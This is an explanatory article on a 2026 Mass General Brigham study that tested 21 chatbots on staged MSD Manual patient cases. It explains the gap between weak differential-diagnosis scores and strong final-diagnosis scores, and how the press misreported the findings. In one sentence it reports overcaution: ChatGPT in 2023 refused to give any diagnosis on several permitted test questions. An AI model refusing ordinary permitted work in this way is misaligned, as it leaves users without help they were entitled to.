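# Early differential versus final diagnosis accuracy in the Mass General Brigham study of 21 chatbots

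## How the study tested chatbots from the first list to the final diagnosis

In April 2026, a team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based hospital system, published a test of 21 large language models on written patient cases. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the accompanying press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models named a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the pertinent information about the patient, but failed more than 80% of the time at the earlier step of listing the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms.

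The two figures seem inconsistent, since a doctor who usually gets the list of possible diagnoses wrong would be unlikely to pick the right one nine times out of ten. The first place to look for an explanation is the test itself, specifically what information the models had when they answered each question and what counted as a right answer.

Medical AI is usually tested with multiple-choice licensing examinations. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, argue that these easily scored examinations misrepresent clinical work, where facts arrive over time and a doctor has to act before all of them are in. They were also concerned that companies now market these models for use by patients. So they gave each model cases in stages and scored its answers at every stage. Several of the same researchers had already used this approach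 in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which tested only ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, with cases from the same source. The earlier paper explains some details of the design more clearly.

### Differential diagnosis, final diagnosis and premature closure

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could still explain a patient's symptoms before tests have settled the matter. If a patient is short of breath, for example, the cause could be heart failure or asthma. Marc Succi, the senior author of the 2026 study, used this pair of conditions to explain the idea in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. The doctor orders blood tests or a scan to tell them apart. The final diagnosis is the single condition the doctor names once test results and other findings have ruled out the rest.

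Doctors use the list to decide which tests to order. They won't test for a condition nobody has thought of, so a good list can include one that the doctor considers unlikely if missing it would be dangerous. The list also has to leave some conditions out, because testing for each extra one takes the patient's time and money and may lead to a procedure with its own risks. Succi told TechTarget that the differential "sets the stage for the entire subsequent medical visit".

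Premature closure means settling on one diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. With the breathless patient, it would mean diagnosing asthma and prescribing an inhaler without checking the heart. The diagnosis could still be correct, but the doctor would have been lucky.

Rao and colleagues believe the models have this fault. They write that clinicians preserve uncertainty and refine the list as they go, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". This is their explanation of the scores. The test recorded whether each answer matched an answer key and did not measure premature closure separately.

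### The models and their settings

The researchers tested 21 general-purpose models from five companies, spanning several generations. They used the models as their makers supplied them, without medical additions, and ran their analyses from January to December 2025. They classed 11 as reasoning models, which developers have trained or set up to work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Maker | Reasoning models | Other models |
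|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, GPT-5 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek V3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Grok 3 |

The researchers ran every model on its default settings and left optional reasoning settings off because they wanted to assess what they call the base models. The label "reasoning model" therefore refers to how a developer built the model, which did not necessarily run with its full reasoning switched on. The researchers also disabled web search, browsing and retrieval wherever a model offered them, and supplied no clinical guidelines, calculators or other tools. They describe the results as a baseline, not as the best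 these systems can do.

### The cases

All 29 cases came from the January 2025 update of the online case studies in the MSD Manual, a medical reference for professionals known in North America as the Merck Manual. Each is a vignette, a short written patient case for teaching or testing. Independent experts write the vignettes, and other experts review them before publication. They are free to read online, so any of the models may have been trained on them, including the answers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Such exposure would, if anything, have raised the models' scores.

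Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 49-yr-old Woman* illustrates the format. The patient comes to an emergency department with a sharp pain on the left side of her chest. It woke her at six the previous morning and has been constant since, spreading towards the center of her chest. Exertion, movement, food and breathing do not make it worse. She has had chills and shortness of breath. Naproxen, a common painkiller, has not relieved the pain, and she has no known heart or lung disease.

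The reader then clicks through a review of systems (a checklist of symptoms elsewhere in the body), the woman's medical history and a physical examination. On the examination page, Merck Manuals describe her as anxious and in some pain, with a fast pulse of 107 beats a minute. Her temperature is 36.8°C, her blood oxygen is 96% and her lungs sound clear.

The first question comes at this point. The reader has to use the history and examination to identify what Merck Manuals calls the "common and/or dangerous differential diagnoses that cannot be excluded", selecting all that apply from a list. No test results are available yet; the first comes two steps later, after a question about what to do immediately. According to feedback on the page, the timing of the woman's pain is unrelated to eating and she ate nothing unusual, which is presumably evidence against one of the options.

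Wrong options can be reasonable. One in Merck Manuals' *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man* is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the case feedback, sepsis can cause low blood pressure and a racing heart, but this man's illness has come on slowly and he has no fever. A model that listed sepsis would be disagreeing with the experts who wrote the case about whether those facts rule it out.

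The wording also varies a little. In the chest-pain case and Merck Manuals' *Exertional Dyspnea in a 76 YO Man*, the reader looks for diagnoses that are common, dangerous or both. For the man with weight loss, the reader looks for any diagnosis that the history and examination do not rule out.

In the final-diagnosis question of Merck Manuals' *Right Testicular Mass in a 28-yo Man*, the reader picks the most likely cause of a solid testicular mass, with no invitation to select more than one option. The first list could have several answers, and its standard was "cannot be excluded" rather than "most likely". Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used 36 vignettes from the Manual in a separate test of three models. Each final diagnosis there also had a single correct option, while they treated the differential as a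 question with multiple answers.

### The order of the questions, and what "early" means

Rao and colleagues sorted the Manual's questions into five types, which come in roughly this order:

1. Differential diagnosis: which conditions the reader cannot yet eliminate.
2. Diagnostic testing: which tests or other diagnostic steps are appropriate, given the current suspicions.
3. Final diagnosis: which condition the patient has.
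4. Management: which treatments or other interventions to recommend.
5. Miscellaneous: points of medical knowledge that bear on the case but not necessarily on this particular patient.

Each model went through each vignette three times, in independent runs, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers report 16,254 responses in total. Dividing by 21 models and three runs gives 258 questions per run, or about nine per vignette. (Three of the models could not read images, and for those the researchers left questions that depended on an image out of the scoring.)

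Those 258 questions are not divided evenly among the five types. Chai and Zomorrodi found a differential question in all 36 of their vignettes, a final-diagnosis question in 33, a treatment question in 31 and a question about relevant tests in only 21. If the 29 vignettes in the 2026 study follow the same pattern, the figure of more than 80% comes from about 30 differential questions, which each of the 21 models answered three times. That is enough to show a consistent weakness on these questions, but it is a small sample of the situations in which a doctor has to list possible diagnoses.

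According to Rao and colleagues' 2023 study, answers to the differential questions rely solely on the history of the present illness, the review of systems and the physical examination. Answers to the final-diagnosis questions also draw on test results and sometimes on further clinical context. The "early" stage therefore comes before the tests but after a clinician has interviewed and examined the patient and written up the findings in an organized way. Someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home is at an even earlier stage, with less information and nobody to organize it, and the study did not test that situation.

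Some vignettes don't follow this simple sequence. MSD Manuals' *31-year-old woman with nausea and increased thirst* has a second differential question after laboratory results and a first diagnosis. Merck Manuals' *Shortness of breath in a 68 y/o man* has three diagnosis questions, each after a further round of results. If cases like these were among the 29, a few of the "early" answers came after some testing and a few of the "final" ones came before the case was complete, though the general order still holds.

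### What carried over from one step to the next

The researchers asked the models each question exactly as the Manual presents it. For most models they used a programming interface, and each new request included all the earlier parts of the case, all the model's earlier replies and a message defining the clinical task. For GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro and GPT-o3-Mini they used the web version and entered the steps one after another in a single session. A poor early list therefore remained in the conversation when the model answered later questions. Chai and Zomorrodi instead gave their models the Manual's correct answers to all the earlier steps before asking the next question, so that no model had to build on its own mistakes.

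A model's answers did not change what happened to the patient in either study. Mass General Brigham says in its press release that the models received the next batch of information even if they had failed at the differential. The vignettes are fixed texts, so they give the test results that the Manual's experts chose to include, whichever tests the model recommends. Succi's description to TechTarget suggests something closer to real practice than this, in which the model forms its own differential, orders its own tests and gets information based on those tests.

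Suppose the breathless patient has heart failure. A model might leave heart failure off its list and recommend no heart test. In a clinic, that omission could delay the diagnosis by days or send the patient home with an inhaler. In a vignette, the next page gives the heart test result anyway, and the model can read the diagnosis from it. The figure of more than 90% therefore measures how often a model can name the disease after somebody competent has chosen the tests, not how often it would have reached the diagnosis by relying on its own list.

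The second task did not depend on success in the first, so a model could do badly on one and well on the other. This makes the two headline figures somewhat less surprising.

### How the researchers marked the answers

Nine co-authors, acting as medical student evaluators, marked the responses against the Manual's answer keys. The models replied in free text, and the evaluators matched each reply to the Manual's options according to a fixed set of rules. Since the Manual phrases its questions as "which of the following", the models presumably saw the same options as any other reader. Arya Rao, the lead author, says in the press release that models struggle at the "open-ended start of a case". That start was open-ended in that several conditions could be correct, but the candidates came from a set list.

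One student scored each response. In 2023, two people had independently scored every response by entering ChatGPT's answers into the Manual's web pages, and they never disagreed. The newer method is a little weaker because a model's prose does not always clearly match an option and nobody checked the individual decisions. However, different students typically scored the three runs of a vignette, and the average scores varied little between runs. Careless or idiosyncratic scoring would probably have made them vary more.

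A response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. From these marks the researchers calculated two measures.

Accuracy is the average share of credit a model earned on a question over the three runs, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Chai and Zomorrodi give an example of partial credit from their own study. Suppose the correct list is pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), asthma, heart failure and bronchitis. A model that picks pneumonia, asthma and heart failure scores 60% for finding three of the five. Their main measure did not deduct credit for wrong options, so it differs from the one in the 2026 study, but the principle of partial credit is the same. Rao and colleagues do not give a formula for partly correct answers, but their results show that these answers earned some credit. In their statistical model, accuracy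 was about 21 percentage points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on differential questions. The gap would have been around 70 points if every imperfect list had scored zero.

The failure rate is the share of questions not answered fully correctly. A single missed or extra option makes an answer a failure. The model in the example above fails, and it would also have failed if it had named all five conditions and added a sixth that the key excludes. The rate therefore does not distinguish between lists that were too short, lists that were too long, and lists with the wrong options. This matters for the claim about premature closure, which predicts short lists in particular.

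The figure of more than 80% is a failure rate. Rao and colleagues write that failure rates for differential diagnosis "often" exceeded 0.80, which is slightly more cautious than the press release's claim that all the models exceeded that level. The figure of more than 90% is a rate of correct answers on questions that normally have one correct option. An answer to such a question is either right or wrong, so a model with 90% accuracy has a failure rate of about 10%. On differential questions, however, a model can get most of the available credit and still fail nearly every time.

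The researchers also combined accuracy in the five types of question into one number from 0 to 1, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted the accuracies on a five-sided chart, with one corner for each type, and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area a perfect model would cover. Because the score is based on area, it falls faster than accuracy does, so a model with 80% accuracy on all five types would score 0.64. The score is meant to reward models that do reasonably well at every stage, since a plain average could be high even if a model did badly at one of them.

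## What the models scored at each stage

Rao and colleagues measured both failure rate and accuracy for each type of question. The models did worse on the differential than on the final diagnosis, by more than 40 percentage points in failure rate but only about 21 points in accuracy.

### Failure rates

All 21 models had failure rates above 0.80 for the differential and below 0.40 for the final diagnosis, according to the medical news service HealthDay (2026). The test had roughly 30 differential questions, so each model gave fewer than about six fully correct lists of possible diagnoses.

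In Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, Succi described the figure as failure to get "the full list of the differential diagnoses". A model could fail in this sense and still have named the patient's actual disease. The failure rate doesn't measure how often that happened.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports that the failure rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. The Week's *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026) similarly puts the top of the range at 90–100%. A rate of 100% may describe only a few cases, because Rao and colleagues broke the failure rates down by the patient's age and sex, and dividing 29 cases this way leaves small groups. In a group of four cases, a model could reach 100% by making one mistake in each case's list.

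Becker's Hospital Review reports that the best models failed on 9% of final diagnosis questions. The worst failed on nearly 40%, a spread of about 30 points. On the differential, every model's overall failure rate was between 80% and 100%, so the choice of model made less difference.

### Accuracy

The models failed the differential more than 80% of the time, but they scored much higher with partial credit. By that measure, the health and longevity website Peter Attia MD reports accuracy of around 75% for the differential and about 85–95% for final diagnosis and management.

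These two numbers imply that the failed lists were often close to correct. The failure rate allows at most a fifth of the lists to be perfect. If a fifth were perfect, the failed lists must have averaged about 69% of the credit for the overall figure to reach 75%. If fewer were perfect, the failed lists must have averaged slightly more.

Rao and colleagues also used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how much the type of question mattered. This statistical model estimates each factor's contribution separately, and here it also allowed for some questions being harder than others. The researchers compared each type with a reference type. The article does not name the reference at that point, but it gives estimates for four of the five types, which leaves diagnostic testing as the reference, and HealthDay confirms this.

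Compared with questions about testing, accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on differential questions (95% confidence interval 6 to 9) and 13 points higher on final-diagnosis questions (12 to 15), a gap of about 21 points between the two.

The results for individual models are broadly similar. GPT-4o was 12 points more accurate on the final diagnosis than on testing, DeepSeek V3 was 15 points more accurate, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 16 points more accurate. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the strongest models in the study, was still 5 points less accurate on the differential than on testing.

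| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (no partial credit) | Above 80% in all models, up to 100% for some in certain scenarios | Below 40% in all models, 9% for the best |
| Accuracy (partial credit) | About 75% | About 85–95%, a range that also covers management |
| Accuracy compared with diagnostic testing | 8 points lower | 13 points higher |

### Why "more than 90%" does not fit the failure rates

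In its press release, Mass General Brigham claims that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. If this meant fully correct answers, every model would have a failure rate below 10%. Describing the rates as "less than 0.40" would then be odd, and a rate of 9% would not distinguish the best models from the rest.

*AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), a Euronews article, reports that success on the final diagnosis ranged from around 60% to over 90% depending on the model. This range fits the failure rates better.

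The press release probably uses accuracy for the final diagnosis and the failure rate for the differential. Accuracy on the final diagnosis seems to have been around 90% or higher. Adding the 21-point gap to an accuracy of 75% on the differential gives 96%, close to the top of the range in Peter Attia MD. The bottom of that range may be the accuracy on management, which was 8 points lower than on the final diagnosis. It is also possible that whoever wrote the press release applied the best models' 91% success rate to all the models.

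Under the first explanation, a failure rate of nearly 40% should mean an accuracy of just over 60%, since a final-diagnosis question normally has one correct option. Accuracy could be higher if some questions had several correct options, or if the evaluators gave partial credit to a response that named the right disease along with a wrong one.

The three runs could also explain part of the difference. Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as a share of questions, and they may have counted a question as failed if the model missed it in any run. A model that answered correctly in two of the three runs would then have 67% accuracy on that question but still fail it. If a model had an 85% chance of answering correctly in each run, independently of the others, it would get all three right 61% of the time, for a failure rate of 39%. The effect would be smaller in practice because a model that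 misses a question once is likely to miss it again.

The article's text does not show which explanation is right because it does not list each model's final-diagnosis accuracy. Readers can check the study's charts, which plot accuracy by stage, and its supplementary table of failure rates.

The mixture matters because people have treated the gap between the two headline figures as a finding in itself. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) puts the figures side by side and reports the researchers' view that this gap separates a search engine from a clinician. Succi told the magazine that the size of the gap between the failure rate on the differential and the performance on the final diagnosis stood out.

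The best models gave fully correct answers to about 91% of final-diagnosis questions but fewer than 20% of differential questions, so the gap between the two stages remains when both are scored by the same measure. The weakest models gave fully correct answers to about 60% of final-diagnosis questions, so they were far from reliable even with the test results. Readers would not learn this from the press release.

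### Testing, management and general knowledge

Accuracy was lowest on the differential, followed by testing, management, miscellaneous questions (which mostly test medical knowledge) and the final diagnosis. Compared with testing, accuracy was 5 points higher on management and 8 points higher on the miscellaneous questions. Failure rates for these three types also fell between those for the differential and the final diagnosis, though they varied between models.

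The models scored lowest at the two stages where a doctor decides what to find out next. Succi told Medical Economics he worries that a model may reach the right diagnosis after ordering too many tests, or after delaying a stroke patient's care by an hour while it works through conditions that should not have been on the list.

The models scored 8 points lower on management questions than on final diagnosis, even though management questions generally come later, when the model has at least as much information. A lack of information therefore can't be the only thing that makes a question hard for these models. Choosing treatments is like listing possible diagnoses in that several options may be right and the model has to find all of them.

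Rao and colleagues also looked at questions with an image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Of the 18 models that could read images, seven were significantly more accurate on these questions than on text-only ones, by 6 to 10 points. The other 11 showed no significant difference. Mass General Brigham describes this as improved accuracy when most models received laboratory results and imaging as well as text. However, the researchers compared different questions rather than the same questions with and without the image, so the image questions may simply have been easier for those seven models.

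### Patients' ages and the hardest cases

Failure rates were highest for cases about young adults and middle-aged patients, particularly on the differential and management. Pediatric cases had lower failure rates at every stage except the differential. Rao and colleagues found no consistent difference between male and female patients.

The age pattern is weak evidence that a patient's age affects how well a model reasons. Each age group contains only some of the 29 cases, so a few difficult diseases could raise the rate for a whole group. In the regression on accuracy, which controlled for question type, neither age nor sex was a significant predictor. The models had trouble with the differential in more than one age group, including in the children's cases, which were otherwise easier.

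Scores differed more clearly between individual vignettes. Some were hard for all five companies' models, and others were easier for all of them. Rao and colleagues take this to suggest broad limitations in reasoning rather than gaps in particular areas of medicine. That is possible, since the companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text, which could well give them a shared weakness.

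But a vignette could also be hard for every model because of how it was written. If its answer key excluded a condition that many doctors would keep on the list, models from all five companies would lose credit for including it. The scores alone do not distinguish a shared weakness in the models from a debatable answer key. Doctors would have to judge whether the models' wrong answers on the hard vignettes were unreasonable.

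### Comparison with ChatGPT in 2023

An earlier test by the same group allows a rough comparison over time. Rao and colleagues tested the January 9, 2023 version of ChatGPT on all 36 vignettes then on the MSD Manual's website. Its accuracy was 60.3% on the differential diagnosis (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 66.6%) and 76.9% on the final diagnosis (67.8% to 86.1%). Across all questions, it averaged just under 72%.

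ChatGPT was significantly less accurate on the differential than on the final diagnosis within most of the individual vignettes, so the 16.6-point gap did not come from a few unusual cases. On several questions of both types, it refused to give any diagnosis, an error that has little to do with narrowing a list too early. On testing and management questions, it sometimes lost credit by recommending tests or treatments that the patient did not need.

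In 2023, ChatGPT did worst on a vignette about a 31-year-old woman with recurrent headaches, scoring 55.9% across all the questions in her case. She had a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor that usually grows in the adrenal gland. ChatGPT did best, at 83.8%, on a 28-year-old man with testicular cancer. Rao and colleagues suggested that it might do better on more common diagnoses, though two cases are not enough to establish this.

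Both studies used regressions. In 2023 the researchers used the miscellaneous questions as the reference type, and subtracting 8 points from each 2026 estimate puts it on the same scale.

| Accuracy compared with miscellaneous questions | ChatGPT, 2023 | 21 models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 16 points lower | 16 points lower |
| Diagnostic testing | 7 points lower | 8 points lower |
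| Management | 7 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Final diagnosis | 1 point lower | 5 points higher |

The differential was about 16 points behind the knowledge questions in both studies. Final diagnosis and management moved up relative to those questions, so the distance between the differential and the final diagnosis grew slightly. (The 2023 figures for testing and final diagnosis were not statistically different from zero, so small changes in those rows may mean nothing.)

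Scores rose at every stage for which there are figures. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90% for the 21 models, compared with about 72% for ChatGPT in 2023. Accuracy on the differential rose from about 60% to about 75%, so the share of credit lost fell from about 40% to about 25%. Succi nevertheless told Medical Economics that differential diagnosis had not improved much over the three years. That description fits the gap between differential and final diagnosis accuracy better than it fits differential accuracy itself. It may also fit the failure rate, but this can't be checked because the 2023 paper reports only partial-credit scores.

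It is hard to tell how much of the 15-point rise reflects better models, because the two tests differed. Succi said both tests used the same set of questions, but the 2026 test had 29 vignettes instead of 36 and drew them from the Manual's January 2025 update. In 2023 the researchers removed every question that depended on an image, but in 2026 they kept those questions for models that could read images. The 2026 average also covers 21 models of different ages, some much weaker than the best available at the time.

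The change in marking may matter most. In 2023 Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a point for each correct decision about an option, which apparently included leaving out a wrong one. If a question has eight options, five of them correct, and a model picks only three of the correct ones, it scores 75%, because it has picked three correct options and left out three wrong ones. If only the correct options it picked earn credit, the same answer scores 60%. The 15-point difference is as large as the apparent improvement. Without knowing the 2026 formula for partial credit, we can't rule out that the new marking made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

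These changes affect the ranking of the stages less than they affect the scores, because each study used one set of marking rules for all its questions. The models scored lowest on the differential diagnosis in both studies.

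## Three readings of the gap

The models scored lowest on differential diagnosis in both of the Mass General Brigham group's tests, but people who study or use these models disagree about what that means. Rao and colleagues believe the models narrow a case down too early. Some hospital doctors think models are good at this task and use them to add possible diagnoses to their own lists. Others accept the low scores but treat them as a starting point, because the researchers switched off web search, optional reasoning settings and other aids.

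Few of these people were responding to each other. HealthDay lists an editorial alongside the paper but doesn't give its title or author, and no letters to the journal or replies from the researchers seem to have followed. The researchers explained their view in the paper and in interviews. The doctors who praise models' diagnostic skill were writing about medical practice in general and did not discuss the study.

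### The authors: models settle on one answer too early

Rao and colleagues contrast clinicians, who keep several explanations open, with models that go straight to a single answer. Going straight to one answer does no visible harm by the end of a case, because the test results then point to one disease. A hospital therefore can't judge from correct final diagnoses how well a model would perform at the start of a case.

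The commentators at Peter Attia MD also suggest that strong final diagnoses may come from the same habit. They compare the model to a contestant in a cooking competition who tastes tomato, basil, mozzarella and bread and says "pizza". The contestant may well be right, but a skilled chef would also consider bruschetta or chicken parmesan, and a great one would ask whether there is pasta underneath. A model that names the right disease for nine patients out of ten may still fail to list the alternatives that would help the tenth.

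Rao and colleagues also warn that if the industry's benchmarks reward only correct final answers, they may reinforce the shortcut and widen the gap between marketing claims and the skills a doctor needs at the bedside.

Succi, the senior author, told Healthcare Innovation that he had expected the models to be better by now, and that he believes their architecture inherently limits them. He said they predict patterns, which takes as much information as possible, but are not very good at getting it. He compared the problem to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models sometimes produce, which he thinks developers can reduce but never remove. Girish Nadkarni, the chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health in New York, who had no part in the study, gave a similar account in *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said chatbots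 mostly match patterns and can't extrapolate to data they don't have.

This goes well beyond the paper, which reports only that the weakness persists across the models tested. Scores can't show that an architecture is the cause. Succi also told Healthcare Innovation that the technology "may get there in five to 20 years", so he doesn't seem to regard the limit as permanent for AI in general.

Rao and colleagues recommend that clinicians supervise the models and use them for tasks with little uncertainty. Succi told Medical Economics that these include writing up visit notes, summarizing records, explaining things to patients in plain language, and billing. A mistake in these tasks might cost money but would not harm the patient. He would be much more critical of a model that orders lab tests, renews prescriptions or answers patients' messages. He admitted that a tired doctor may approve a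 model's output without really checking it, as some already do with junior colleagues' notes, and that he knows no way to prevent this entirely.

Two things weaken the paper's reading that models settle on a diagnosis too early. First, it contrasts models with clinicians, but no clinicians took the test, and the paper states that the study was not designed to answer questions about human performance. Its account of a doctor who keeps uncertainty open describes good practice rather than measured performance. Second, Succi's own example of harm is a model that delays a stroke patient's care by working through needless conditions. That model would have failed by considering too many possibilities, not too few.

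### A general practitioner's support and caveats

Susana Manso García, a Spanish general practitioner who was not involved in the study, broadly agrees with the researchers. She belongs to the working group on AI and digital health of the Spanish Society of Family and Community Medicine. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, she praised the study's design and the number of models, and called the weakness in differential diagnosis its most significant finding. She sees it as a direct challenge to the idea of using these systems as autonomous diagnostic tools, but would still use them to support professionals, particularly in structured tasks.

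Her caveats are more specific than those of most commentators:

- Written vignettes leave out the conversation between doctor and patient, and much of the context of a real case.
- The cases are public, so the models may have met them in training.
- The models had no external tools or clinical databases, which could make them look worse than they would in an integrated system.
- Medical students judged the answers, which brings in some subjectivity.
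- The PrIME-LLM score is new, and few others have validated it.

None of her caveats concerns the rule that one missed or extra condition makes a whole list a failure.

### Clinicians who use models to widen their own list

Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026) describe models' abilities in almost the opposite way. In *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, these three University of California San Francisco hospitalists (doctors who care for hospital inpatients) write that language models "excel in the creation and prioritization of differential diagnoses", particularly in complex cases where the cause is still unclear.

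They illustrate this with a 70-year-old woman with heart failure and stomach cancer that has spread, who comes into the hospital short of oxygen. Her doctor suspects pneumonia and worsening heart failure, but after three days of antibiotics and diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) she needs even more oxygen. The doctor and a colleague describe the case to a model without identifying her, and it suggests lung damage from her chemotherapy drug, paclitaxel, which they had not considered. The doctors consult the lung specialists and start a steroid, and she goes home on the seventh day.

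The 5R's are five steps for using a model this way:

1. Right task: use a model when stuck on a difficult diagnosis, but not in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, or to check drug doses and interactions.
2. Right model: choose a reasoning model for a complex differential. Tools that search the medical literature are better for specific factual questions.
3. Right input: write a short summary of the case, then ask for a ranked list with evidence for and against each condition, including any that would be dangerous to miss.
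4. Review and reconcile: check the claims against a trusted reference and compare the two lists. If the model agrees with everything, ask it to argue against the leading diagnosis.
5. Reflect on reasoning: spend a minute working out why the model thought of something the doctor had missed.

In the fifth step, premature closure is a possible reason why the doctor missed a diagnosis. Here the doctor, rather than the model, may have settled too early, and the model's list is a way to notice it.

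Barish and colleagues ask less of a model than the Mass General Brigham test did. Their doctor starts with her own list, so one good suggestion can help, and she can ignore the bad ones. In the test, a model had to produce the whole list alone, with nothing extra on it. A list that missed two conditions and added an unnecessary one would fail, but it could still have mentioned paclitaxel. The doctor in the example could also describe a chest X-ray and three days of failed treatment, far more information than the models had at the first question.

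The 5R's are advice, and the paclitaxel case illustrates how that advice might work. Barish and colleagues base their confidence mainly on simulated studies in which models solved complex cases as well as experts or better, and they acknowledge that few studies have been done in real care.

Andrew Parsons, a doctor and medical educator at the University of Virginia, is not surprised that language models diagnose well. In *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, written for The Conversation, he explains that experienced doctors carry "illness scripts", mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who gets it and how it develops. They diagnose by matching the patient to a script, and he says language models have learned similar patterns from the medical literature. He also cites an April 2026 study in which an OpenAI model outperformed experienced doctors on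 real emergency patients.

Succi and Parsons both call the models pattern matchers. Succi concludes that the models need a nearly complete case, while Parsons thinks much of a doctor's work is also matching a few symptoms to a disease.

Parsons thinks doctors are still better at deciding what to do next. He imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is the more immediate danger, so his doctor recommends monitoring the tumor instead. A model can list both options with their statistics, but a doctor who knows the patient can better judge which one suits him.

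This seems to reverse the ranking in the study, where models did better on management than on the differential. But the Manual's management questions have fixed answers, unlike the decisions that interest Parsons. By "diagnosis" he mostly means naming the likely disease, which a model can do while leaving other possibilities off its list. His article therefore supports a model's first guess more strongly than its full differential.

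A longer list of diagnoses also has drawbacks. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany told interviewers that models could broaden the range of possible diagnoses and so encourage a "shotgun" approach, with too many tests. When very unsure, the trainees still preferred to ask an experienced colleague. These are users' impressions, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models always settle on one answer.

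### A baseline for models without tools

On the third reading, the models did badly, but the result may be specific to the models tested. Rao and colleagues call their results a baseline. They write in their limitations section that the aids they left out may improve performance, "particularly for downstream tasks", meaning the later stages of a case. These aids include agentic tools, which let a model carry out steps such as querying a database by itself. If tools help most in the later stages, they might help least with the early differential, though the study did not test this.

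The commentary at Peter Attia MD, in a section headed "A baseline, not a ceiling", suggests that a system with a patient's full history, diagnostic references and a structured way of working might build and rank a differential more systematically. It leaves open whether this would close the gap. The commentary also accepts the study's account of premature closure. The two readings are compatible, because a bare model may well settle on a diagnosis too early and better equipment may reduce that tendency.

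Succi told Medical Economics that someone would inevitably ask why the team had not used a specialized medical model. He answered that most people don't use one, because patients turn to ChatGPT or Claude and most primary care doctors lack the infrastructure for more specialized tools. The Inquirer cites a West Health-Gallup Center survey of about 5,600 adults in which one in four used chatbots for health information. Of these, 14% had skipped seeing a provider because of what the chatbot told them.

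That is a good reason to test general-purpose chatbots, but a weaker reason to test them with search and optional reasoning switched off. As the Attia commentators point out, people who use these products can search the web, attach documents and turn on extended reasoning. The study therefore tested the models in a more limited form than many users have.

The baseline reading doesn't justify relying on better-equipped systems either. The Attia commentators draw a comparison to drug approval, where promising early results are not enough. They want evidence from real clinical use that a particular system improves patients' outcomes before anyone trusts it with diagnosis.

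### How "not fully correct" became "misdiagnosed"

Many people learned of the study from headlines, which described a different result. In the paper, a failure is a question "not answered fully correctly". Mass General Brigham wrote in its press release that the models failed to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis", which makes an incomplete list of possible diagnoses sound like an unsuitable one. Journalists then wrote about diagnoses rather than a list of possibilities. Becker's Hospital Review wrote in its headline that chatbots "miss initial diagnoses", and Iraola Iribarren opened the Euronews article with a failure to produce "an appropriate early diagnosis", though the rest of the article is more careful.

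Rai (2026), in *Relying on AI for health advice?*, an article in India's Business Standard, made the strongest claim, that chatbots "misdiagnosed medical conditions in over 80 per cent of early clinical cases". Rai added that the models tend to generate many possibilities and often fail to rank the right one first. But the study's questions asked for a selection, not a ranking, and the study's researchers claim the reverse of Rai's point about generating many possibilities.

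The Washington Post story in the Inquirer says the models were "wrong 80% of the time". In Futurism, Victor Tangermann called chatbots "staggeringly incompetent" at medical advice and contrasted the ambiguous cases with "more straightforward cases" that included examination findings and lab results. The straightforward cases were the ambiguous ones at a later stage, after those findings and results had been added.

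The error also reached a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), describes chatbots as giving "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases". The page carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

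A misdiagnosis means telling a patient that they have a disease they don't have, or missing the one they do. Under the definition in the paper's methods, a list could fail without making either error. Nobody seems to have published this objection to the scoring.

### What the companies said

The companies did not dispute the study's numbers in any statement that news outlets reported. According to the Inquirer, OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI did not respond. Anthropic said it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions. Under Anthropic's usage policy, diagnosis and patient care are high-risk uses, and a qualified professional must review anything the AI contributes to them.

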